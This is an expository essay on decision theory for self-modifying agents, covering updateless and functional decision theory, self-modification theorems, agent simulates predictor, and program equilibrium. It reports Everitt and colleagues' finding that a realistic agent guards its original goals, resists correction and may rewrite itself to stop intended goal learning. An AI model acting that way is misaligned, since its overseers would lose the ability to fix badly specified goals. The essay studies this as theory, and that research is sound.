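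An EDT agent wants to commit to refusing some requests. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and predicts the agent perfectly. The researcher writes to the agent asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. When the letter arrives, the EDT agent pays, because paying means there is no scandal.

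Before any letter arrives, the EDT agent can see that paying is a terrible policy. An agent that pays loses $100 million with a probability of 99.6% and $150 million with a probability of 0.4%, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. An agent that refuses gets the letter only if there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million. If the EDT agent knew about the scheme in advance, it would give up almost $99.6 million to become an agent that refuses.

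### Counterfactual mugging

A hitchhiker who pays is better off than one who stays in the desert, but in *counterfactual mugging*, an agent that pays can see that it will get nothing in return. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $1,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and she asks the agent for the $100.

Neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent pays. The money can't cause a prize to appear, and the agent already knows that it has missed the prize. But if either could commit before the toss, it would. With a perfect predictor, an agent committed to paying expects

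½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

while an agent that will refuse expects nothing.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the payment is *c*, the prize is *M*, and she is right with probability *q*. Committing is worth −*c*/2 + *qM*/2 and refusing is worth (1 − *q*)*M*/2, so committing is better when

*q* > ½ + *c*/(2*M*).

For these stakes the threshold is 55%, which is higher than the hitchhiker's 50.03% because the payment is a tenth of the prize rather than a thousandth. If the agent also has to spend $100 to rewrite itself, the threshold rises to 65%.

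A CDT or EDT agent that foresaw this game could install a rule for it, another for drivers and another for blackmailers, but these rules wouldn't cover situations it hadn't thought of. It could instead make a single general change and, from then on, follow whichever policy looks best according to the beliefs it holds now. This makes it updateless. The change covers the coin, the driver and the letter about the scandal, including versions nobody has described to the agent. But the beliefs it held when it made the change will permanently influence what it does, even where they are wrong.

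An updateless agent still learns from what it observes. Its policy may be to take another road if the bridge is out, and it needs to see whether the bridge is out to follow that policy. When it hands over the $100, it knows that the coin landed heads. It pays because a policy of paying on heads had an expected value of $450 before the toss.

### Acting as if already committed

Agents that follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, would pay without making any commitment first. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, a UDT agent chooses among whole policies and treats its choice as setting the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.

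An agent that chooses among policies can still give in to blackmail if it evaluates them causally. An updateless version of CDT would refuse an ordinary blackmailer, who reads the agent's current code. It would still give in to the researcher who has the original code, because its choice has no causal effect on that code. A UDT agent treats the old code as another instance of its own algorithm. It reasons that if it accepts the patch, the researcher will have foreseen that, so it accepts and no virus arrives.

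Functional decision theory (FDT) reaches the same acts by a similar route, and its formula shows how. Let *P* stand for an agent's beliefs, *G* for its map of what depends on what, *x* for what it has observed and *V* for the value of the outcome. A CDT agent chooses the act *a* that maximizes

E[*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*].

This is the expected value of doing *a*, given the observation. An FDT agent chooses the *a* that maximizes

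E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)].

Here the agent uses its observation only to identify which output of the procedure it is setting, not to rule out worlds in which it would have seen something else.

In counterfactual mugging, *x* is heads. The CDT agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing and keeps its money. The FDT agent considers what follows if its procedure outputs "pay" on seeing heads. It would lose $100 in half the cases and collect $1,000 in the other half, where the predictor consulted that same output. Its expected gain is $450, so it pays.

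*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares predicting an agent from its decision function to judging people by their reputation, which may make the idea less strange. The driver has an opinion of how the agent decides, and the agent takes into account that her opinion is probably right.

An FDT agent has to distinguish predictors from mere correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the distinction with a thought experiment about a CDT agent that receives two offers. The first would bind it, before the prediction is made, to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. The second would bind it not to smoke, in a world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The agent accepts the first offer because it improves its chance of a million dollars. It rejects the second because giving up smoking would not remove the lesion. An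 FDT agent leaves the $1,000 and smokes without needing either offer.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. Commitments take foresight and can cost money, and an FDT agent doesn't need to make them. Parfit would reject this inference, for the reasons he gave against Gauthier. The practical advantage is harder to dismiss, because a CDT agent has no time to commit when a driver comes along unexpectedly.

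### Would a theory choose itself?

A decision procedure is *reflectively stable* if an agent using it would not choose to replace it. Neither CDT nor EDT is reflectively stable when the agent expects to meet good predictors. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham discussed a closely related property under the name *self-recommendation*. As Richard Pettigrew defines it, a theory is self-recommending if it is a permissible choice by its own standards. This is slightly weaker than reflective stability, because an equally good rival may also be permissible by those standards.

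Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. They report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that their theory does not endorse its own use and regard the resulting inconsistency over time as rational.

Stability is easy to achieve in bad ways, though. A program that never considers changing itself is stable. So is son of CDT, which has already made every change that a CDT agent would want but still pays the researcher who has the old code. No theory is stable in every situation, either. An FDT agent would stop using FDT if someone offered it a large enough reward for stopping.

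Defenders of sophisticated choice, in which an agent plans around what it will later do, also object that a sophisticated CDT agent is not dynamically inconsistent, because it never adopts a plan and then fails to follow it. It foresees that it won't pay on heads, so it never plans to pay, and on this view nothing in its conduct needs repair.

Dai replied that a sophisticated agent would still rewrite itself if it could. Before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays on heads, so it does not endorse its own way of choosing. The defender can answer that rewriting is just another option, and one a sophisticated planner should take. This seems a fair defense of the agent's consistency, but the defender still concedes Dai's point about what the agent would become, which matters more for predicting what a self-modifying program will do.

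Foresight doesn't always stop CDT from following a plan it ranks below another, either. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* describes a two-stage game. First the agent takes either a closed box alone or the closed box and a second box, which adds nothing. A predictor has already put $100 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one. Then the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

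| Plan | If the predictor expected one box | If it expected two |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet on a right prediction | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet on a wrong prediction | $75 | $75 |
| Take two boxes, bet on a right prediction | $25 | $25 |
| Take two boxes, bet on a wrong prediction | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage, a CDT agent that trusts the predictor bets that the prediction is right, whichever boxes it took. Taking one box and betting that the prediction is right is worse in both columns than taking two boxes and betting that it is wrong. Taking two boxes and betting that the prediction is right is also worse in both columns than taking one box and betting that it is wrong. So by choosing one at a time, the agent ends up with a pair of choices that it would never make if it could fix both together.

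Binding itself to a plan could still make this agent poorer. Suppose it is sure that the predictor expected it to take one box. The best plan it can then see is to take two boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, which it expects to bring $175. But a reliable predictor would have foreseen this, so the agent would lose $25. It would have gained $125 by taking one box and betting that the prediction was right. When a CDT agent chooses a commitment after the forecast has been made, it ignores what its choice indicates about the forecast, just as it does when choosing an act.

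### When agents leave themselves alone

An agent would be reckless to rewrite itself for the sake of a bargain if self-modifying agents tended to ruin themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem about when they don't ruin themselves. In its model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy that will pick its next action. Choosing a different policy is a self-modification. The agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step, and utility earned one step later counts γ times as much, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

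Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to come from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present policy | Gives itself goals that are always met |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy, whatever it installs | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it installs | Makes only harmless changes |

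One example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its goal of winning with a function that always returns the top score. A hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent predicts that its later self would then have no reason to play well, and because it judges that outcome by its current goal of winning, it leaves the goal unchanged.

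A realistic agent values an action *a* that installs policy π′ after history *h* at

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*(*h*′) + γ*V*<sup>π′</sup>(*h*′)],

where *u* is its present utility function, *h*′ is the history one step later and *V*<sup>π′</sup> is the value of letting π′ take over from there. The theorem is that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by its original goals. The proof is short. Suppose π′ would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so installing π′ must have a lower expected value than keeping the old policy, and an optimal agent would not install it. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches.

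In the hitchhiker case, a CDT agent in the desert judges by its present goals and foresees what its new code will do, yet it installs a policy that gives away $1,000 in the city for no further benefit. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes *modification-independence*, meaning that the agent's observations can depend on what it has done in the world but not on which policies it has installed. The hitchhiker case violates this condition because the agent observes whether the driver stops, and she is more likely to stop for an agent that has become a payer.

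The condition therefore excludes a driver who reads the agent. Everitt and colleagues call it mainly a technical assumption, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It is false for a transparent hitchhiker. Without it, the same formula assigns a higher value to becoming an agent that pays, so a realistic agent would rewrite itself. The theorem gives no reason to think that a rational agent would refuse such a deal.

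A driver in this model can still respond to anything the agent does openly. She can look at its record of paying other drivers, or at a deposit that it will forfeit if it doesn't pay. If the agent publishes its code, she can respond only to the publication, so false code works as well as the real code. The model can therefore represent reputation and escrow, but not a policy that others can check by inspecting the agent itself.

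Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent protects the goals it started with. If its designers specified them badly, it will resist correction. If its designers meant its goals to develop as it learned, it may rewrite itself to stop that kind of learning.

### Small errors that grow

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it only comes close. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted utility. By step *t*, they show, self-modification can leave such an agent with a policy whose expected loss from then on is as large as

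min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is all the utility there is to lose. The first comes from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step *t* counts as only γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ at the start, so an agent with a tolerance of ε may accept any δ up to ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the most the agent can lose grows like this:

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 100 |
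|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 901 | 85 |
| 918 | 100 |

A less patient agent can deteriorate faster. If γ is 0.9, the total at stake is 10, and the agent can lose all of it by step 67.

Self-modification is less dangerous for agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount factors, which Tětek and colleagues also studied. These errors cause some loss, but the ability to self-modify doesn't make the worst case any worse, because the agents never adopt a policy they judge to be bad. If an agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at every step and γ is 0.99, it loses at most 2 out of 100, however long it runs.

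These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that agents would usually do so badly. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to change itself. In their model, that knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, since the agent's reasoning about its errors can contain the same errors.

Tětek and colleagues keep the condition of modification-independence, so their agents don't meet drivers who respond to their code. With such a driver, even a perfect optimizer could make a trade that its designers would hate. Suppose it can gain one unit of utility today by installing a policy that will earn it nothing from step 500 onwards. With γ = 0.99, that future loss of up to 100 units counts as at most 0.66 today, so the agent accepts. The trade is correct by the agent's own standard, but designers sometimes add discounting only because the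 distant future is too hard to compute. In that case, the agent would be giving up something they still care about.

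## Formal analysis: when the agent can outthink its predictor

If a driver can read a hitchhiker's code, the hitchhiker has a reason to become an agent that pays. But if the hitchhiker can also read the driver and thinks much faster than she does, then before deciding whether to pay, it can calculate whether she will stop. Once it knows, paying her $1,000 looks like a waste whether she will stop or not. A capable program that deals with people or smaller programs could often be in this position, and may lose the ride because of its extra ability.

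### Agent simulates predictor

Vladimir Slepnev described this problem in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem* and called it "agent simulates predictor". It is a version of Newcomb's problem, again with $1,000,000 in the closed box and $1,000 beside it, but the predictor has a modest computer and the agent has a huge one. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, so it reasons about the program in general terms.

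The agent runs the predictor's code to learn whether the closed box is full, then treats the contents as fixed. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing. So the agent takes both. The predictor can't follow the agent's simulation, but it can tell that the agent will take both boxes whatever the result, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A one-line program that always takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily determine its choice from its code.

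An updateless agent can fall into this trap even though it leaves the $1,000 behind when the boxes are transparent. The usual designs are updateless only about what the agent has observed. They still use everything the agent has calculated, including the result of simulating the predictor.

The LessWrong contributor orthonormal proves a version of the result in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. The proof uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and proves that every theorem of PA is true. The agent searches for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take only one box.

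| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a certain length | All PA proofs | The closed box alone | $1,000,000 |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a certain length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can't run the predictor's endless search, but it can prove that the predictor will forecast one box exactly when the agent takes one box. Taking one box therefore pays $1,000,000, and the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff.

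In the second row, the predictor's search has a limit, so the agent can trace the whole search and learn its result. Whatever the result, the first proof the agent finds leads it to take both boxes. The predictor finds a short proof that the agent will do this, so it leaves the box empty.

The agent in the first row may work through an astronomical number of proofs, so it isn't simple. It wins because it can rely on the prediction being right without finding out what the prediction is.

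The agent in the second row can't prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent, and a commenter on the post grants that taking both boxes might therefore be correct. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would get it nothing, but can't prove that it would get a million.

### The integer game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which the weaker player, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, gains when the agent does badly. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and can simulate the human completely.

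The human knows little about UDT except that it predicts people very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. So she writes 9 and gets $9, and the agent gets $1. She has no reason to try for 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it might write any number.

Soares and Fallenstein call this result "uncomfortable" because the better predictor loses to a human who can't simulate it. They compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage. Although she doesn't physically move first, the agent's number depends on hers and not the other way around.

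The agent is already predictable, since it always writes ten minus the human's number. It would do better to commit to a fixed number if enough people could tell that it had. Suppose it always writes 5, and a share *s* of the people it meets can tell and write 5 too, while the rest write 9 regardless. It then earns 5*s* dollars a game on average, compared with $1 for adapting to everyone, so always writing 5 earns more if *s* is above 20%. Against a human who never checks, the agent's best choice is to write 1.

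One reply is that a truly updateless agent would consider which kind of player people prefer to bully, and would refuse to be that kind. Few people in this debate would object to that ideal, but it is hard to write an algorithm that achieves it. The version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein specify searches for proofs about what would follow from each of its own policies. When the human has settled on 9, it can prove that writing 1 pays a dollar, and it finds nothing better.

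They credit the game to Slepnev. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?*, a participant who couldn't find the game in the post they cite claims he thought of it first. He also believes that Gary Drescher, another writer on decision theory, simplified the game into the agent simulates predictor problem to capture something about real-life bargaining.

### Choosing a policy before thinking further

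An agent that loses because it knows too much when it decides could decide earlier. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) develops a design that does this, called *policy selection*. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where simple programs bet on which claims will turn out true.

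An agent that has time to run its inductor for *n* stages first runs it for a much smaller number, *f*(*n*), and then picks the policy with the highest expected payoff. It then runs the inductor to stage *n* and uses the policy to turn the final probabilities into an action. The later computation can affect the action only through the policy, which stays fixed.

Demski suggests log(*n*) as one possible choice of *f*(*n*). With base-2 logarithms, an agent that runs for a million stages would pick its policy at about stage 20, and one that runs for a billion would pick it at about stage 30.

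Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the same kind of inductor as the agent for *g*(*n*) stages, which is fewer than *n*, so the finished agent could simulate it. If *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*), the predictor can rerun the agent's early stage and find which policy the agent picked. At that stage the agent can't yet compute the prediction, but it can work out that the prediction will match its policy. It therefore picks a policy of taking one box, and the predictor fills the box.

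The early stage also adapts to how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor fills it whenever it thinks the chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, which earns it just under $50 extra on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent takes one box every time, because each percentage point of doubt would cost it $10,000 and gain it only $10.

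In another of Demski's examples, the designer is the predictor. She builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it goals that don't include flowers. She reads its code carefully and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses a policy before working out that it exists, that policy will include planting the flowers. Choosing a policy early no longer solves the problem so easily if the agent starts with sense data or axioms about itself, because it can then immediately infer that it exists.

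The method depends on *f*, which sets when the early stage stops. If that stage runs too long, its probabilities will reflect the fact that the agent would do better to ignore, but if it stops too soon, its probabilities and the policy based on them will be nonsense. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on where to stop.

Richard Ngo suggested in the comments that an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much, but also give more power to a stage that knows very little. He thinks no general solution exists, because an agent could only be sure which information to ignore after it had thought about all of it. But he thinks a particular choice of *f* might work well for the situations an agent actually meets. That seems right, and it means that choosing *f* well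 depends on predicting those situations.

The agent also keeps following the policy it chose at an early stage. Demski expects that it would rarely want to switch to another policy that runs equally fast, since it could simply do whatever it believes the other policy would do. But this works only if the policy it chose is clever enough to reason that way. A bad choice at the twentieth stage can still be in force at the millionth, so the agent faces a smaller version of the danger of committing too early.

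### Learning to be predictable

An agent that learns from experience may never discover that it would earn more by being predictable. Learning programs commonly try random actions now and then to see what happens. Suppose an agent usually takes both boxes but, at random, takes only the closed box 1% of the time. A predictor that can't foresee the random choices expects both boxes every time and leaves the closed box empty. The agent therefore gets $1,000 when it takes both boxes and nothing when it takes one. It concludes that taking one box is a mistake, because it has only seen what happens when it does so unexpectedly.

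*Predictable exploration* is a way around this. If the agent experiments on a schedule the predictor can work out, such as every hundredth round, the box will be full on those rounds and the agent will learn what it was missing. But if the agent can work out the schedule too, it already knows what it will do, and its estimates for the other options become unreliable. Policy selection deals with this by choosing experiments that look random to the early stage but are predictable with more computing power.

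The simplest way for an agent to become predictable is to compute less. A predictor can then keep up with the agent, but the agent also becomes worse at everything else it does. Policy selection is meant to avoid most of that loss, because the agent uses a short computation only to choose its policy.

Predictable experiments can also be dangerous if the agent tries out single actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates will usually learn that others take advantage of it. Demski considers trying out whole policies instead, such as cooperating slightly more often than the other player seems likely to. This policy rewards cooperation and is hard to exploit badly, but it isn't an equilibrium, since the other player gains by cooperating slightly less. A shrewd opponent who can see how the agent learns might also train it by defecting until it tries something more generous.

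Policy selection also seems to fail in a case called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, but only if the agent crosses as an experiment. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would indeed lead to 0. By Löb's theorem in logic, an agent that can follow this reasoning can turn it into an actual proof that crossing leads to 0, so it stays put. Choosing a different *f* only delays this. Demski offers the argument as a sketch, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted in the comments that it works.

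### Is the problem fair?

Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* uses Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness, in which only the agent's acts and predictions of them can affect its payoff. The predictor can forecast only agents below a certain complexity, so two agents that both take one box could get different amounts because one used a short rule and the other a long calculation.

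Slepnev answered that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, all basically equivalent, and this problem fits none of them. He had found no such class for ordinary programs and left open whether anyone could.

Another reply is that the problem would be fair if it were repeated many times and the predictor had seen all the earlier rounds. The predictor would then learn the agent's habits from its behavior, whatever its code looked like. Even a very impatient agent would have reason to take one box. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round. That is worthwhile only if the agent values the next round at less than a thousandth of this one. The incentive to take one box disappears in the final round if everyone knows it is the last.

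A third participant defines a fair problem as one that captures something about the real world, and a fourth objects mainly to predictors that could not physically exist. A weak predictor meets both standards about as well as any predictor can, because real predictors have limited time and make mistakes.

Slepnev's answer matters for judging decision theories, because failing an unfair test needn't count against a theory. It matters less to an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself, since the agent loses the same $999,000 whether or not the test is fair. The predictor also doesn't favor short programs as such. It would fill the box for a complicated agent if it could tell what that agent would do.

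### How much simplicity is enough

These analyses all concern idealised agents, not systems that anyone has built. The version of UDT that loses the integer game would need to determine whether proofs exist at all, which no computer can do in general, and the results on policy selection hold only as *n* grows without limit. The analyses can't show how much a real program would gain by simplifying itself, though they do suggest how to think about the drawbacks.

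Suppose others predict a share *f* of an agent's decisions (this *f* has nothing to do with Demski's). Being predictable gains the agent *g* on each of those decisions, after subtracting anything the simple rule does badly there. On each of the rest, a simple rule loses *d* compared with the agent's full abilities. Simplifying everything gains *fg* per decision and loses (1 − *f*)*d*, so it pays when

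*fg* > (1 − *f*)*d*,

or equivalently when *f* > *d*/(*g* + *d*).

| Gain on a predicted decision | Share of decisions others must predict |
|---|---|
| One tenth of *d* | 90.9% |
| Equal to *d* | 50% |
| 10 times *d* | 9.1% |
| 100 times *d* | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times *d* | 0.1% |

When the driver was right 99% of the time, becoming a payer was worth $979,010 to the hitchhiker. If one decision in 10,000 is of that kind, an agent gains by following a simple rule for every decision, as long as the rule loses less than about $98 on each of the others. So an agent that expects rare but enormous bargains might accept making worse decisions the rest of the time. Most agents would do better to look for a way of becoming predictable that loses less on ordinary decisions.

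The agent could simplify only the decisions that a predictor tries to predict. For example, it could write a short routine for dealing with drivers, hand control to it when one arrives, and take control back once the routine has paid the fare. An agent playing many rounds might learn to do this if it noticed that predictors cooperate when it cooperates without doing much computation.

The agent can also stay complicated and prove one fact about itself, such as "this program will pay any driver who brings it to the city". Checking a proof is often quick even when finding it took enormous effort, so a weak predictor may be able to check a proof it could never have found.

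To compare these, suppose an agent will make 1,000 decisions, 50 of which others predict. Let *g* be $100 and *d* be $10. Suppose also that telling the two kinds of decision apart costs $1 each time, that producing a proof costs $500, and that 80% of predictors can check the proof.

| Design | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule for everything | $5,000 | $9,500 | −$4,500 |
| Simple rule for predicted decisions only | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
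| Complicated agent with a proof | $4,000 | $500 | $3,500 |

The proof becomes the best choice if more than 90% of predictors can check it. Other made-up numbers would change the order, but simplifying everything can beat the partial version only if sorting the decisions takes away more value than the agent's abilities add on the decisions nobody predicts.

The partial version has a weakness that the table doesn't show. A hitchhiker could have a three-line routine that pays the driver from its wallet, and a sophisticated planner elsewhere in its code that empties the wallet before the routine runs. A driver who reads only the three lines will be cheated. She needs to know that nothing else in the program can stop the payment. So partial simplification usually also needs a proof about the whole agent, though a short routine should make that proof easier to find.

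Predictors with little time may accept much weaker evidence. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants searched the other program for a string of text that meant "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. Filan thinks this doesn't quite make sense on reflection, but that such tricks can be better than nothing for a reader that can't do much computation. Both an agent that intends to cooperate and one that intends to cheat could win such a reader's trust by adding one line of text, without simplifying anything.

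A complicated agent is also limited in what it can prove about itself. If its choice in the city depends on a long simulation of the driver, there may be no short proof that it will pay, so it has to make that choice in a way that doesn't depend on the simulation. It can still run the simulation and know that the driver will stop, as long as it pays her anyway.

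## Theorems about agents that can read or simulate each other

So far, the predictor has mostly followed a fixed rule, such as giving a ride to anyone who seems sure to pay. If both sides are programs, each can read the other's code, and whoever writes one has to consider how the other will react to it.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's code and outputs an act, and the players then get the payoffs of the underlying game. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by replacing their own program alone. The usual test is a prisoner's dilemma that the players meet only once:

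| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) points out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. It describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program has identical code and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets a payoff of 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

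A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself just has to compare two texts, but the arrangement is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the same program in Python instead of C++, both programs defect. A list of acceptable programs would help a little, but someone would have to draw it up in advance. An agent that rewrote itself this way would benefit only if it knew its partners' exact source code.

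### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

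Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, although it might seem that both searches would fail because each depends on the other succeeding first. Call two separately written versions FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and *B* the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if *A* is provable, so PA proves "if *A* is provable, then *B*". In the same way, it proves "if *B* is provable, then *A*".
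2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each half. So PA proves "if '*A* and *B*' is provable, then *A* and *B* are true".
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever PA proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it also proves *S*. So PA proves "*A* and *B*".
4. Both programs find a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *S*". Suppose *L* is provable. PA can check proofs, so it can prove that *L* is provable, which together with *L* gives a proof of *S*. By the theorem's assumption, *S* is then true. This argument shows that if *L* is provable, then *S* is true, which is what *L* states. So PA has proved *L*, and *S* follows.

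No real computer can search through every possible proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) therefore limits FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. The reasoning above makes the proofs longer, but under reasonable assumptions about the proof system, the added length grows only about as fast as the number of digits in *k*. A limit of a million characters, for example, has seven digits. Once *k* is large enough, the argument fits within the limit and the two programs cooperate. The theorem guarantees that such a *k* exists but does not give its value.

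Critch also proved that any two programs, even if they are written differently, cooperate if each provably cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Their limits on proof length must be high enough and allow for the length of the other's code. So an agent can adopt this policy without knowing how its partners wrote theirs.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

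FairBot may defect against a program that cooperates with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when a length-limited FairBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its partner cooperates while the partner in fact defected, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while its partner cooperates and gets 0.

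The mirror-image program does cooperate, but FairBot has no short proof that it does. More generally, proving that a search for proofs up to a given length will fail may take a proof longer than that length. Duclaux and colleagues leave several pairings undecided for this reason.

Whether a CDT agent cooperates with FairBot can depend on when it decides. Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms, printing their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so a CDT agent deciding then would print "defect". But no program can defect against FairBot and still have FairBot cooperate, so an agent that would print "defect" can't get the payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator. A CDT agent that chose its program beforehand would see that its choice affects what the other program reads. If it expected to face FairBot, it would gain by submitting FairBot too.

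### Cooperating after a simulation

Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, but a program can still run it. The simplest approach is to simulate the other program's response and copy it, but two programs that do this simulate each other forever.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two copies of this program play each other, each program in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending it, so the chance that the chain has more than *n* programs is (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With ε = 5%, the average chain has 20 programs, and fewer than one in a hundred has more than 100. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that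 move, and so on back to the first program.

This program is slightly exploitable. With ε = 5%, it cooperates with a constant defector one time in 20, so on average it gets 0.95 and the defector gets 1.10. The defecting player would still have done better by submitting the same program as the opponent, which would have earned 2. At these payoffs, two copies of the program remain an equilibrium for any ε up to one half.

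If two programs behave alike, the method treats them the same way, even if their code differs. The method depends on the simulated program being unable to tell that it is in a simulation. This holds by definition in a program game, because each program receives only code and random numbers.

### Which outcomes are possible

Mutual cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. He showed that a set of payoffs is available in some program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least their *minimax* payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible.

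In the proof, each program again checks whether the other program exactly matches the expected one. If it does, the program plays its assigned part, and otherwise it holds the other player to the minimax payoff. Tennenholtz restricted the theorem to programs without loops, so that all of them finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends the theorem to general programs by making payoffs shrink as programs take longer to run.

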